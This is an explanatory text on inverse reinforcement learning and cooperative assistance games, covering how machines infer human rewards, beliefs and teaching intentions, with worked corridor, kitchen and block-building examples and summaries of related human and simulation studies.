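Maximum-margin methods start from the constraints that apply to a perfect chooser, then use Ng and Russell's heuristic of picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. In the two-way corridor, going left scores 1 more than going right if the goal is coffee and 1 less if it is tea, so the method picks coffee. With the coffee machine, going left scores 2 less if the goal is coffee and 1 less if it is tea. A version that tolerates violations at a penalty would pick tea because the violation is smaller. In both cases the method returns one answer and doesn't indicate how close the alternatives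 came.

Bayesian IRL keeps the whole distribution over reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, place a prior on reward functions and update it with an exponential likelihood like the one above. A designer can put background knowledge into the prior. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits worlds where most states carry almost no reward, while a prior that peaks at both extremes suits tasks with a few valuable goals. They prove that if the expert behaves optimally and the learner sees the full policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which means the older method implicitly used a prior too.

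They also prove that a learner that must act on a fixed belief should maximise the average reward under that belief. Suppose the machine must choose one of the three options for the person in the corridor. If it believes there is a 32% chance that she wants coffee, the coffee machine is worth 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3. Going left is also worth about 1.3 and going right about 1.7, so the machine should go right. This holds only once the machine has stopped learning; before then, asking her might be better.

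In their calculation, however, Ramachandran and Amir treat the softmax denominator as the same for every reward function. In the corridor, it is 64.7 for coffee and 11.1 for tea. Ignoring that difference discards the evidence from the options she passed over, so a left turn would give coffee a probability of 73% whether or not the coffee machine was there.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart and colleagues, describes maximum-entropy IRL, which infers a person's reward from how often they take different actions. The method chooses the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy while matching the average features of the recorded behaviour, such as the share of miles driven on motorways. This choice assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. When the reward is a weighted sum of features and actions have predictable results, the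 distribution is a softmax over whole trajectories. The learner adjusts the weights until simulated behaviour has the same averages as the recordings. If someone turns left on 73 mornings out of 100, the fitted value of left exceeds that of right by ln(73/27), or about 1. The method can handle inconsistent behaviour, and was tested on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from taxis. It needs plenty of data or an extra constraint, because after a single left turn the best-fitting difference is infinite.

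Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe these methods, in terms of the cooperative game, as ways for the machine to estimate θ when the human follows a fixed policy. The methods differ in their priors and in how reliable they assume that policy is, but in all of them the human acts as if alone.

### Learning generosity from onions

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used maximum-entropy IRL to learn how generous two groups of people were in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen and scored points for each onion soup they delivered. The left-hand chef had onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef had to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef could help the other player by putting an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this took time away from making soup.

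The 300 participants were US adults, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three one-minute rounds without knowing that their partner was a computer program. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations (0.28 and 0.21) were larger than the difference, so the groups overlapped heavily. The groups did not differ significantly in the third round. Participants whose partner had helped them in round two shared significantly more in round three, which suggests that one minute with a helpful partner can also affect how much people share.

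The researchers cut the first round into 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when they put it down. In 476 of them, the onion went to the other player. A player who put an onion in their own pot was also not putting it on the bridge, so the learner could use both what the player did and what they did not do. It used the method from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The network received 18 numbers describing the kitchen, including the player's position and whether an onion lay on the bridge.

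Oliveira and colleagues summarise each learned reward function by its sharing ratio, the average reward along sharing trajectories divided by the average along cooking ones. The ratio was higher for the function learned from Latino participants than for the one learned from White participants. Both ratios fell between those for functions learned from recordings in which players always shared and recordings in which they never did. Without further training, the order stayed the same in six new kitchen layouts, including some where sharing took more steps than cooking.

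A second test applied the learned values to a different problem. An agent with a regular income had to decide at each step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers matched "the other player has an onion" to "the other agent has money", and an onion in one's own pot to having money oneself. Having money oneself had a weight of 1 in both versions, while the other agent having money had a weight of 0.27 in the Latino-trained version and 0.08 in the White-trained one. The Latino-trained agent donated more often.

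The kitchen results are decent evidence that IRL can recover a difference in average behaviour and apply it to similar situations. The donation test adds little, because the researchers linked onions to money by hand, and an agent that places more weight on another's money will tend to give more away. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in it. It is also uncertain whether the difference is cultural. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning also affected behaviour. Participants received a flat fee, so being generous reduced their points but not their pay.

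### Comparison with human observers

People also infer goals from actions, so another test is whether Bayesian inference reaches the same conclusions people do. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 120 participants animations of a human and a robot working together in a maze of locked doors. The human wanted one of four coloured gems, and the robot could fetch keys and open doors. At several points in each animation, participants marked the gems they thought might be the team's goal. Half of the participants also saw an instruction from the human to the robot.

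In the model, the team followed a softmax policy in which Q was the negative cost of the shortest plan to the gem. The language model GPT-3 estimated how probable the words of an instruction would be under each plan. Across 20 animations, the model's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at R = 0.96 when the model and the people were given the instruction as well as the actions, and at R = 0.93 when they were given only the actions.

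In one maze, the human could reach the green gem alone, the red gem was closest to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were closest to a blue door. The human asked the robot to unlock the blue door. For both people and the model, yellow and blue immediately became the likelier goals. Someone who wanted green wouldn't have needed to ask, and someone who wanted red would have asked for the red door, so much of the inference depended on the requests that the human didn't make.

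Instructions mattered most at the start. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| Observer | First judgement | Middle judgement | Last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The high correlations mean that the model describes well how people, on average, interpret such scenes, but they are weaker evidence that it would correctly infer real people's intentions. Ying and colleagues made the animations with a planning program and some manual changes, so the characters behaved much as the model assumed. They also chose the amount of randomness in the policy to fit the same human judgements.

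To keep the computation manageable, they modelled the human and the robot as a single mind with one shared plan. They acknowledge this is peculiar, because a robot that already knew the plan would not need an instruction.

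## Teaching by the human and its interpretation by the machine

People give instructions because they expect better help afterwards. The shared reward in a CIRL game gives the human the same motive, since she also receives the reward from whatever the machine does after learning from her. She can therefore benefit from giving up a little reward now to be understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this trade-off in apprenticeship games, which have a learning phase, where the human and the machine take turns, and a deployment phase, where the machine acts alone.

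### Paperclips and staples

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives the example of a person who needs office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much she values paperclips relative to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. She goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. At the start, the machine treats all values of θ as equally likely.

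Once the machine acts alone, it gets no more evidence about θ, so it should act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in their second theorem, which extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about fixed beliefs. For example, if the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, a machine that sees two staples should act as if θ were 1/6.

IRL assumes an "expert" who acts as if alone. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. A machine that assumes this and sees two staples calculates a mean of 1/4 for θ, so it makes 90 staples. It makes the mixed batch only if she made one of each.

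Suppose θ is 0.49, so she prefers staples very slightly. Her options are:

| Person makes | Reward now | Machine makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.02 | (0, 90) | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | (50, 50) | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| (2, 0) | 0.98 | (90, 0) | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The greedy choice gains her 0.02 now but loses her 4.10 later, because the machine can't tell from it whether she prefers staples slightly or strongly.

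Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while the mixed choice is worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips become the better choice above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each. The mean of θ over that range is still 1/2, so the machine's best response does not change, and the two policies are best responses to each other.

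This example proves the paper's third theorem, that in some apprenticeship games the human's best response to a machine that expects expert demonstrations is to give a different kind of demonstration. In symbols, br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E, where π_E is the expert policy and br(π) is the best response to π. The theorem doesn't establish how large the benefit of teaching is. In this game, teaching raises the total, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3.

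### Demonstrations on a map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid where the reward depended on closeness to several known points. In the first half of the game, a simulated human steered the robot from the middle of the map. The robot then started from a random place and steered itself, using the reward function it had inferred with maximum-entropy IRL.

Computing the best demonstration exactly was too slow, so they approximated it by choosing the trajectory τ that maximises

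φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory, and φ_θ is the average total the robot expects from someone with reward parameter θ. The first term rewards a good route, the second penalises a misleading one, and η sets the balance between them. In the paper's example, the expert goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward.

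"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random reward functions, with 3 features and with 10. With instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward by acting on its estimate, the estimated rewards had less error, and the behaviour they implied was closer to that implied by the true rewards. The F statistic, which compares the effect of the demonstration type with the background variation, was above 962 for each of these three measures (p < 0.0001). On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. The difference was reliable for simulated humans who knew which algorithm the robot was using, but these results are not evidence about real people.

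A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the human to be, which works like β. The robot lost the least reward when it expected a moderately noisy human. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing, as with β = 0 in the corridor. If it expects perfection, many reward functions predict the same best route, and the human has no way to show which one is right. If it allows for some noise, it can learn from small differences between routes.

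### How people demonstrate

In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they are teaching. In their model, the more strongly a demonstration would lead an observer to the right reward function, the more likely a teacher is to choose it. They illustrate this with even numbers. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only even numbers, but a learner who saw only the first would probably conclude that "even" means "2".

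In the first experiment, 60 online participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other half for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. To reach the goal in the upper right, a participant could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first could also have meant a goal in the lower right, so going up first was clearer. On average, those teaching a partner took the clearer route on 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others. They did so even though arriving at the goal would have identified it.

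The second experiment, also with 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or worth −2 points. Participants who were just playing took efficient routes. Those teaching crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain ones, and sometimes looped back and forth between safe colours. A standard IRL algorithm learned the tile values better from the teaching demonstrations, although it had no model of teaching. This supports CIRL's basic prediction, though the participants were teaching other people rather than machines.

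### A machine that expects to be taught

A machine can learn more from a person's teaching if it interprets her actions as teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a human is "pedagogic" if she takes into account what the machine will conclude from her actions, and a machine is "pragmatic" if it interprets her actions on the assumption that she does so. A "literal" machine assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone.

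The block-building task of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how each kind of behaviour responds to the one before. The task starts with a stack of two blocks. The person adds one block, and then the machine adds another. Shape A has both new blocks at the side, while shape B has one at the side and one on top. Suppose the machine starts by giving A a probability of 20%.

1. A person who acts as if alone puts her block at the side if she wants A. If she wants B, she is equally likely to put it at the side or on top.
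2. A literal machine that sees a block at the side raises the probability of A to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. It still thinks B more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the person had put hers on top, it would have been certain of B. Nothing she can do will get her A.
3. A pedagogic person anticipates this. If she wants B, she puts her block on top, because this is harder for an error-prone machine to misread. If she wants A, she puts it at the side.
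4. A pragmatic machine expects this behaviour, so when it sees a block at the side it concludes that she wants A, and builds it.

If the literal machine starts with probability b for A, a block at the side can raise this to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the machine assumes the person to be. This is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. The pragmatic machine's conclusion relies on a small difference in how well the two placements serve a person who wants B, and that difference would disappear if the literal machine in step 2 never made mistakes. With β = 1 for the literal machine, a block at the side raises the pragmatic machine's probability of A to only 31% if the pragmatic machine assumes β = 1 for the person, and to 71% if it assumes β = 5.

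Fisac and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where further reasoning of this kind changes nothing. The human follows the softmax rule, and the machine uses the same rule as its likelihood. The value Q of a human action includes the help that will follow, so it depends on the machine's new belief b′. But b′ depends on how likely the action was, which depends on Q. The algorithm works backwards from the last round and searches for mutually consistent values of Q and b′.

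One test used a simulated kitchen. Soup requires puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad requires chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. In one game, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A literal robot never works out that she wants soup. Given the same actions, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so it makes the soup.

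With four recipes, the probability of making the right meal was:

| Human's rationality | Literal robot, human acts as if alone | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large except when the human is very noisy. However, the simulated human in the last column behaved exactly as the robot expected, so the results show the benefit of teaching only under that condition. They do not show how often real people would behave as the robot expects.

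### When the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic machine can read too much into the actions of someone who isn't teaching. In the block task, a person who wants B and acts as if alone puts her block at the side half of the time, and the pragmatic machine then builds A. If people want A 20% of the time and teach perfectly when they teach, the chances of getting the right shape are:

| Machine | Person is teaching | Person acts as if alone |
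|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 100% | 60% |
| Literal | 80% | 80% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the pairings never come out in a different order, apart from ties, in any game where both players share the payoff. Write H₀ for the literal human, R₀ for the machine's best response to her, H₁ for the human who teaches R₀, and R₁ for the best response to H₁. The payoffs U then satisfy

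U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because teaching R₀ is at least as good as ignoring it, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. It is therefore safer for the machine to overlook the person's teaching than to assume she is teaching when she isn't.

The proof assumes that people who are teaching behave as the model predicts. Milli and Dragan checked this with the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. The machine had to identify which of the eight possible assignments of safe and dangerous colours was true. As predicted, a pragmatic machine did significantly worse with people who were just playing than a literal machine did with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the literal machine did slightly better than the pragmatic one, which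 the theory doesn't predict. That difference was not statistically significant, so the test showed no benefit from expecting to be taught, but it didn't show harm either.

Part of the explanation is that some people who had been asked to teach didn't. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. They also simulated people who mixed the two kinds of behaviour from one action to the next. The pragmatic machine was right 97% of the time when everyone mixed them equally, and 90% when each person had their own mixture, estimated from the data. Even at 90% it would have beaten the literal machine, so real people must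 have departed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the pragmatic machine the mixture model didn't help, even though that model predicted people's behaviour much better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction need not lead to better inference. To put their example in terms of drinks, suppose that two of three coffee drinkers turn left and one waits, while two of six tea drinkers wait and four turn right, so that only waiting leaves it unclear which drink someone has.

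A third of tea drinkers wait according to the correct model, and two thirds according to the wrong one. The correct model makes the nine observations four times as probable. But a machine that starts at even odds and uses the correct model gives each person who waits a 50% chance of wanting tea, while the wrong model gives 67%, which is the true share. The probability of getting all nine drinks right is 0.125 with the correct model and 0.148 with the wrong one. (The paper's formula for the second figure has one factor of 2/3 too many.) The wrong model predicts better only because its error offsets the error in the even prior, since two thirds of the people drink tea. The example is therefore a reason not to judge a model of people by its predictions alone, but it doesn't justify using worse models.

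Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend pragmatic machines by arguing that they give people more control. In the example, a person can never get shape A from the literal machine, but she can get either shape from the pragmatic one once she knows how it interprets her. This argument is strongest when people use a machine often enough to learn how it interprets them, and weakest when they use it for the first time. Their test was a simulation, so it doesn't show how quickly people would learn this.

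### Behaviour that draws out information

The machine can also act to make the person's behaviour more informative, even if she isn't trying to teach. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) study a machine that announces its policy before the human chooses hers in each round. In their maze game, the two control a cart on a 7 × 7 grid. The machine can unlock two of the four doors around the cart at any moment, and the human moves the cart. Only she knows where the three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, are. The machine in effect designs a maze for her by choosing which doors to unlock.

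Someone who always walks to the same room reveals only that it is her favourite. If another layout makes that room hard to reach, her new route shows what she wants next and how far she will walk for it. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that a machine able to create any environment could create one in which a perfectly rational human's policy reveals her reward function, up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. Neither change affects which policies are best. The researchers acknowledge that being able to create any environment is a very strong assumption.

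The practical algorithm is less demanding. After each round, it keeps the reward functions that fit everything the human has done, picks one at random and follows the policy that would be best if that function were correct. If the policy is wrong, her response can rule out some of the remaining candidates. Under mild conditions, which include a perfectly rational human whose whole policy the machine can observe, the average loss per round approaches zero. The machine never obstructs her purely as an experiment, because each policy is meant to help with a goal she might have.

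In simulations, the algorithm soon lost much less reward than standard IRL, which saw the human's behaviour in only one maze. A Bayesian version also improved faster with varied mazes when the human was imperfect (β = 10) and the machine saw only her path. These results are averages over 5 and 10 runs with simulated partners, who knew the machine's policy in advance. A real person would first have to work out which doors were going to open.

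### Teaching someone whose beliefs you can't see

A good demonstration depends on what the learner already expects. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) studied this in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with the roles reversed so that a robot teaches a person how it makes decisions. Suppose a delivery robot takes a two-step detour around some mud. The person can infer that the robot avoids mud but not how strongly, and might expect it to take a four-step detour elsewhere. But the robot's penalty for crossing mud equals that of three extra steps, so it drives straight through instead. This second demonstration is informative because it contradicts what the person expected.

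Standard IRL measures how informative a demonstration is by changing one action at a time and seeing which reward functions it rules out. Lee and colleagues instead sample reward functions that the learner might currently believe, work out the route the learner would expect under each, and compare it with the robot's actual route. The robot shows the demonstration that shrinks the set of possible reward functions the most, updates its model of the learner, and repeats.

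Lee and colleagues tested the method on 216 people, who watched demonstrations and then predicted the robot's route in new settings. On hard tests, people taught with the new method were right 44% of the time, compared with 37% for the older method. On easy tests they were right 83% of the time, compared with 90%, and the overall difference was not significant. People taught with the new method also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. A demonstration that would teach an ideal Bayesian learner the most can be too big a step for a person.

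A person teaching a machine has to guess what the machine believes. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, asked people to teach by choosing two ways of doing a task and indicating which was better. A learner that chooses the comparison itself doesn't know the answer in advance, so on average it can gain at most one bit of information per round, equivalent to halving the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that rules out three quarters of the possibilities, which is two bits. After three such rounds, 1/64 of them remain instead of 1/8. In simulation, a learner whose teacher knew exactly what it believed needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own comparisons.

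This advantage shrinks when the teacher's beliefs about what the learner knows are out of date. Suppose several members of a family teach a robot to set the table at different times. One shows it where the mugs go, and another, who wasn't there, unnecessarily shows it again. In a simulation with four alternating teachers, outdated beliefs of this kind removed part of the advantage. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore had the learner report what it had understood. It either summarised its average belief, or modelled what the particular teacher thought it believed and chose the true statement that would correct the teacher's view the most.

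Mirenzi and Admoni tested both kinds of report with 101 people, each of whom alternated with a simulated ideal co-teacher. The learner ended up closer to the true reward with tailored reports than with summaries or no reports. When they counted only the improvement from the participants' own rounds, tailored reports still beat no reports but did not beat summaries. So there is good evidence that knowing what the learner has understood helps people teach, but weaker evidence that the learner needs a model of the teacher's beliefs to tell them.

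## Imagining what another person would see and believe

People have outdated beliefs about the physical world as well as about what a learner knows, and the same action can imply opposite goals depending on what the person believes. In the kitchen where someone swaps the coffee and the tea while a person is out, suppose that opening the cupboard with the drink she wants is worth 2 to her, opening the other is worth 0, and β is 1. She comes back and opens the left cupboard, where the coffee used to be. If she thinks it is still there, she would do this 88% of the time when she wants coffee and 12% of the time when she wants tea, so a machine that started at even odds should now give coffee a probability of 88%. A machine that assumes she knows about the swap would give coffee 12%. If there is an even chance that someone told her, the two cases cancel out and the machine learns nothing about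 which drink she wants.

In the original CIRL game, both players see the same state, so the game can't represent a person who sees something the machine doesn't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a version without this assumption. It adds a set of observations for the human (H), a set for the machine (A), and a rule O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A) that gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state s′ and both players' actions. Each player's policy depends only on what that player has observed and done. For example, the machine may see a person walk up to a cupboard, but it doesn't receive the view from where she stands.

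### The likelihood of an action when her view is private

To interpret what she does, the machine has to consider everything she might have seen. Suppose for simplicity that the machine knows the true states s₁ to s_T and saw her take actions a₁ to a_T. The likelihood of those actions is

P(a₁ … a_T | θ) = Σ over o₁ … o_T of Π_t P(o_t | s_t, a_t₋₁) · P(a_t | b_t, θ)

where Π_t means that the terms for all the steps are multiplied together. The parts are:

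- P(o_t | s_t, a_t₋₁) is the probability that she observes o_t, given how things stand and what she has just done. It depends on matters such as where she is facing and whether a door blocks her view.
- b_t is the belief she holds after that observation. The machine computes it with Bayes' rule from her previous belief, her last action and o_t, so it also has to assume a starting belief b₀.
- P(a_t | b_t, θ) is the probability that someone with this belief and this reward parameter takes the action. It is usually the softmax rule, with each action's value averaged over the states she considers possible.
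- The sum runs over every sequence of observations she could have received, because the machine doesn't know which one she did receive.

The person in the corridor is the shortest possible example, with one step and two possible observations. She turned left, past a nearby coffee machine. The probability that she wants coffee is 32% if she could see the machine, and 73% if, as far as she knew, it wasn't there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she couldn't see it, perhaps because an open door was in the way.

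- If she wants coffee, she turns left with probability 0.5 × 0.114 + 0.5 × 0.731, or 0.423.
- If she wants tea, she turns left with probability 0.5 × 0.245 + 0.5 × 0.269, or 0.257.

The probability that she wants coffee is 0.423 / (0.423 + 0.257), or 62%. The machine should average the likelihoods, as here, and not the two conclusions, which would give 53%. A left turn is more probable if she couldn't see the coffee machine, so the turn is itself evidence about what she saw. The calculation gives a joint belief about her wish and her view:

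| | Wants coffee | Wants tea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not see the coffee machine | 54% | 20% | 74% |
| Could see it | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The machine has raised its probability that she couldn't see the coffee machine from 50% to 74% based on one turn. Coffee remains the more likely wish unless the machine's initial probability that she could see the coffee machine was at least 78%.

### Three kinds of counterfactual

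So far the machine has had to consider actions she didn't take. When she can't see everything from where she stands, it also has to consider what she would have seen had she taken them. People often choose a route because of what they expect to find along it, so the value of an action includes these expected observations:

Q(b, a; θ) = R(b, a; θ) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b′; θ)

Here P(o | b, a) is the probability she assigns to observation o if she takes action a, b′ is the belief she would hold after seeing o, and V is the value to her of acting well from that point.

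Suppose the nearby coffee machine is gone, but she has heard there may be one round a corner on the right. If she wants coffee and goes right, she will either find the machine, worth 4, or carry on to the right-hand café, worth 1. If she wants tea, she will walk past any machine, so going right is still worth 2 to her. The figures below are for β = 1, without discounting.

| How probable she thinks the machine is | Value of going right if she wants coffee | Probability that she wants coffee after a left turn |
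|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% |

She went left each time, so she never looked round the corner. These figures all depend only on what she expected to see there, not on whether a machine is really there.

To decide what to do, the machine also needs to know how she would act if it behaved differently. Suppose she is about to miss the coffee machine in the corridor and the machine can point it out. If she wants coffee, this raises her expected reward from 1.7 to 3.6, because she will stop there 84% of the time. If she wants tea, it lowers her expected reward from 1.7 to 1.6, because she will stop there by mistake 9% of the time. To work out these effects, the machine needs to know her preferences and predict what she would see after each of its actions, what she would then believe, and what she would do.

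The same comparison matters when judging afterwards whether the machine helped. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that whether one person helped another depends on both the difference the action made and the intention behind it. Their model of these judgements therefore combines inferring the intention with simulating what would have happened without the action. If she would have found the coffee machine anyway, pointing it out was well meant but made no difference.

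### Who claims that CIRL needs this

An agent's sensory trajectory is the sequence of observations it receives over time, and it is counterfactual if it belongs to a course of action not taken. Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment*, a chapter in the proceedings of a workshop on active inference, that machines could learn human values through CIRL. They add that this requires imagining "the likely counterfactual sensory trajectories of everyone involved" as the agents pursue a joint goal and converge on a shared generative model.

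Safron and colleagues make this claim in a single sentence, citing a 2015 paper by Karl Friston and Chris Frith, and offer no derivation or simulation of their own. Their chapter sets out a research programme, and they write elsewhere in it that practical implementations of CIRL "remain unclear". Later researchers have built small agents that keep separate models of themselves and others, as in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025).

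The claim is too strong for the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, where the machine has to consider the actions she didn't take but not a different view of the world. When observations are private, the claim is right about the exact likelihood, because the formula explicitly includes her expected observations. A machine could still do without them in a narrow task, such as predicting which way coffee drinkers turn in one familiar corridor, where it can count past turns. It needs to simulate what she would observe when the corridor changes, or when it has to predict what she will do after it tells her something.

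*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Safron, 2025) makes the related argument that artificial agents which can suffer damage and "die" may develop causal models of themselves, the world and others, and may come to care for others. It doesn't mention CIRL, so it supports the general importance of modelling other agents but not the specific claim about CIRL. It also describes simulations in which agents that could observe a partner's condition helped only when that condition affected their own drives. A machine can therefore model someone's situation without having any reason to improve it. In an assistance game, the shared reward provides that reason.

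### The cost of imagining

Suppose the person has 4 possible actions and 3 possible observations at each of 5 steps. The likelihood formula sums over 3⁵ = 243 sequences of observations, which is manageable. But each term depends on the values she gives to her actions, and to compute those exactly the machine has to look ahead through every action she could take and every observation that could follow. Each step has 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, so there are 12⁵ = 248,832 paths for each value of θ. Ten values of θ give nearly 2.5 million paths, and a sixth step would multiply this by 12.

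*Sophisticated Learning* (2023) describes a tree search of this kind for an agent planning its own actions. The agent updates its beliefs inside each simulated branch, including its beliefs about how the world works, so it can account for how a future observation would improve its later plans. To model a person this way, a machine would have to simulate her search, starting from a guess at her beliefs.

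The machine can reduce the computation by sampling. *Blueprints of the Mind*, a university course text, describes a theory that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall by running several slightly different mental simulations and noting how many end in collapse. Similarly, the machine could follow 1,000 randomly chosen branches instead of all 248,832. If it uses them to estimate a probability near one half, the typical error is about 0.016. However, the sampled branches still come from the machine's assumptions about her.

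Solving the whole game is harder than interpreting one person's actions. Emmons and colleagues point out that a partially observable assistance game is equivalent to a two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the tiling puzzle. In CIRL the human's only private observation was θ, but here she makes another at every step. By the fifth step she has one of 243 private histories, and a coordinator choosing her decision rule has to assign one of four actions to each. That gives 4²⁴³, or about 10¹⁴⁶, rules for a single value of θ. The faster update of Malik and colleagues doesn't apply without changes because it requires the human to know the true hidden state.

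### Why data can't directly correct the simulation

A machine can check its prediction that a person will turn left by observing whether she does. If she turns left, it can't check its prediction of what she would have seen around the right-hand corner, because nobody went there. It also can't check its assumption about what she saw from where she stood, because it doesn't receive her observations. An active inference agent has the same problem, because it revises its beliefs to fit its own observations, which don't include hers.

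Her actions do provide indirect evidence, but more than one combination of belief and desire may explain them. Suppose the machine has watched her for 300 mornings, and she turned left on 73% of them, turned right on 27%, and never used the coffee machine. One explanation is that she wants coffee and doesn't know the coffee machine is there. Another is that she knows about it but dislikes its coffee so much that using it is worth −5 to her, while she feels the same as before about the two cafés. Under the second explanation, she would use it about once in 1,500 mornings and would have an 82% chance of avoiding it for all 300. If the machine started at even odds between these explanations, it should now give 55% to the first. The observations have hardly helped it decide whether to tell her about the coffee machine, which she would want to hear about only if she doesn't know it is there.

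More data can make matters worse if a machine wrongly assumes that she always sees the coffee machine, and considers only the original preferences for coffee and tea. After ten mornings with seven left turns and three right turns, it would put the probability that she prefers coffee at about one in 800,000, because only the tea hypothesis could explain why she never stops. Neither hypothesis fits well, since a real tea drinker would have turned right far more often than left, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses it is given.

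The machine can get better evidence by asking her what she noticed, tracking her gaze, or pointing to the coffee machine and watching what she does. If she hadn't known about it and wants coffee, she will probably stop. If she dislikes its coffee, she will almost certainly walk on. Pointing would separate the two explanations much faster than another 300 mornings of watching, but it changes what she knows. The machine learns how she acts once she knows, and can no longer observe what she would have done that morning without being told. Records of other people can fill some of this gap if we assume that those people resemble her in the relevant ways.

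### How people infer beliefs and desires together

People constantly make inferences of this kind about one another. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested a mathematical account of how they do it, called Bayesian theory of mind. In this account, an observer assumes that the person being watched forms beliefs from what they can see and then plans reasonably well. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's beliefs and desires from their movements.

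In the first experiment, participants watched animations of a hungry student walking across a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. There were three trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), so at least one was always missing. A building could hide the far spot from the student but not from the participants. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he could see it.

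In one kind of scene, the student can see the Korean truck nearby but walks past it and behind the building. He finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one. People tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although the scene has no Mexican truck. He would have had no reason to walk past the Korean truck if he liked it best, or to turn back if he preferred the Lebanese one.

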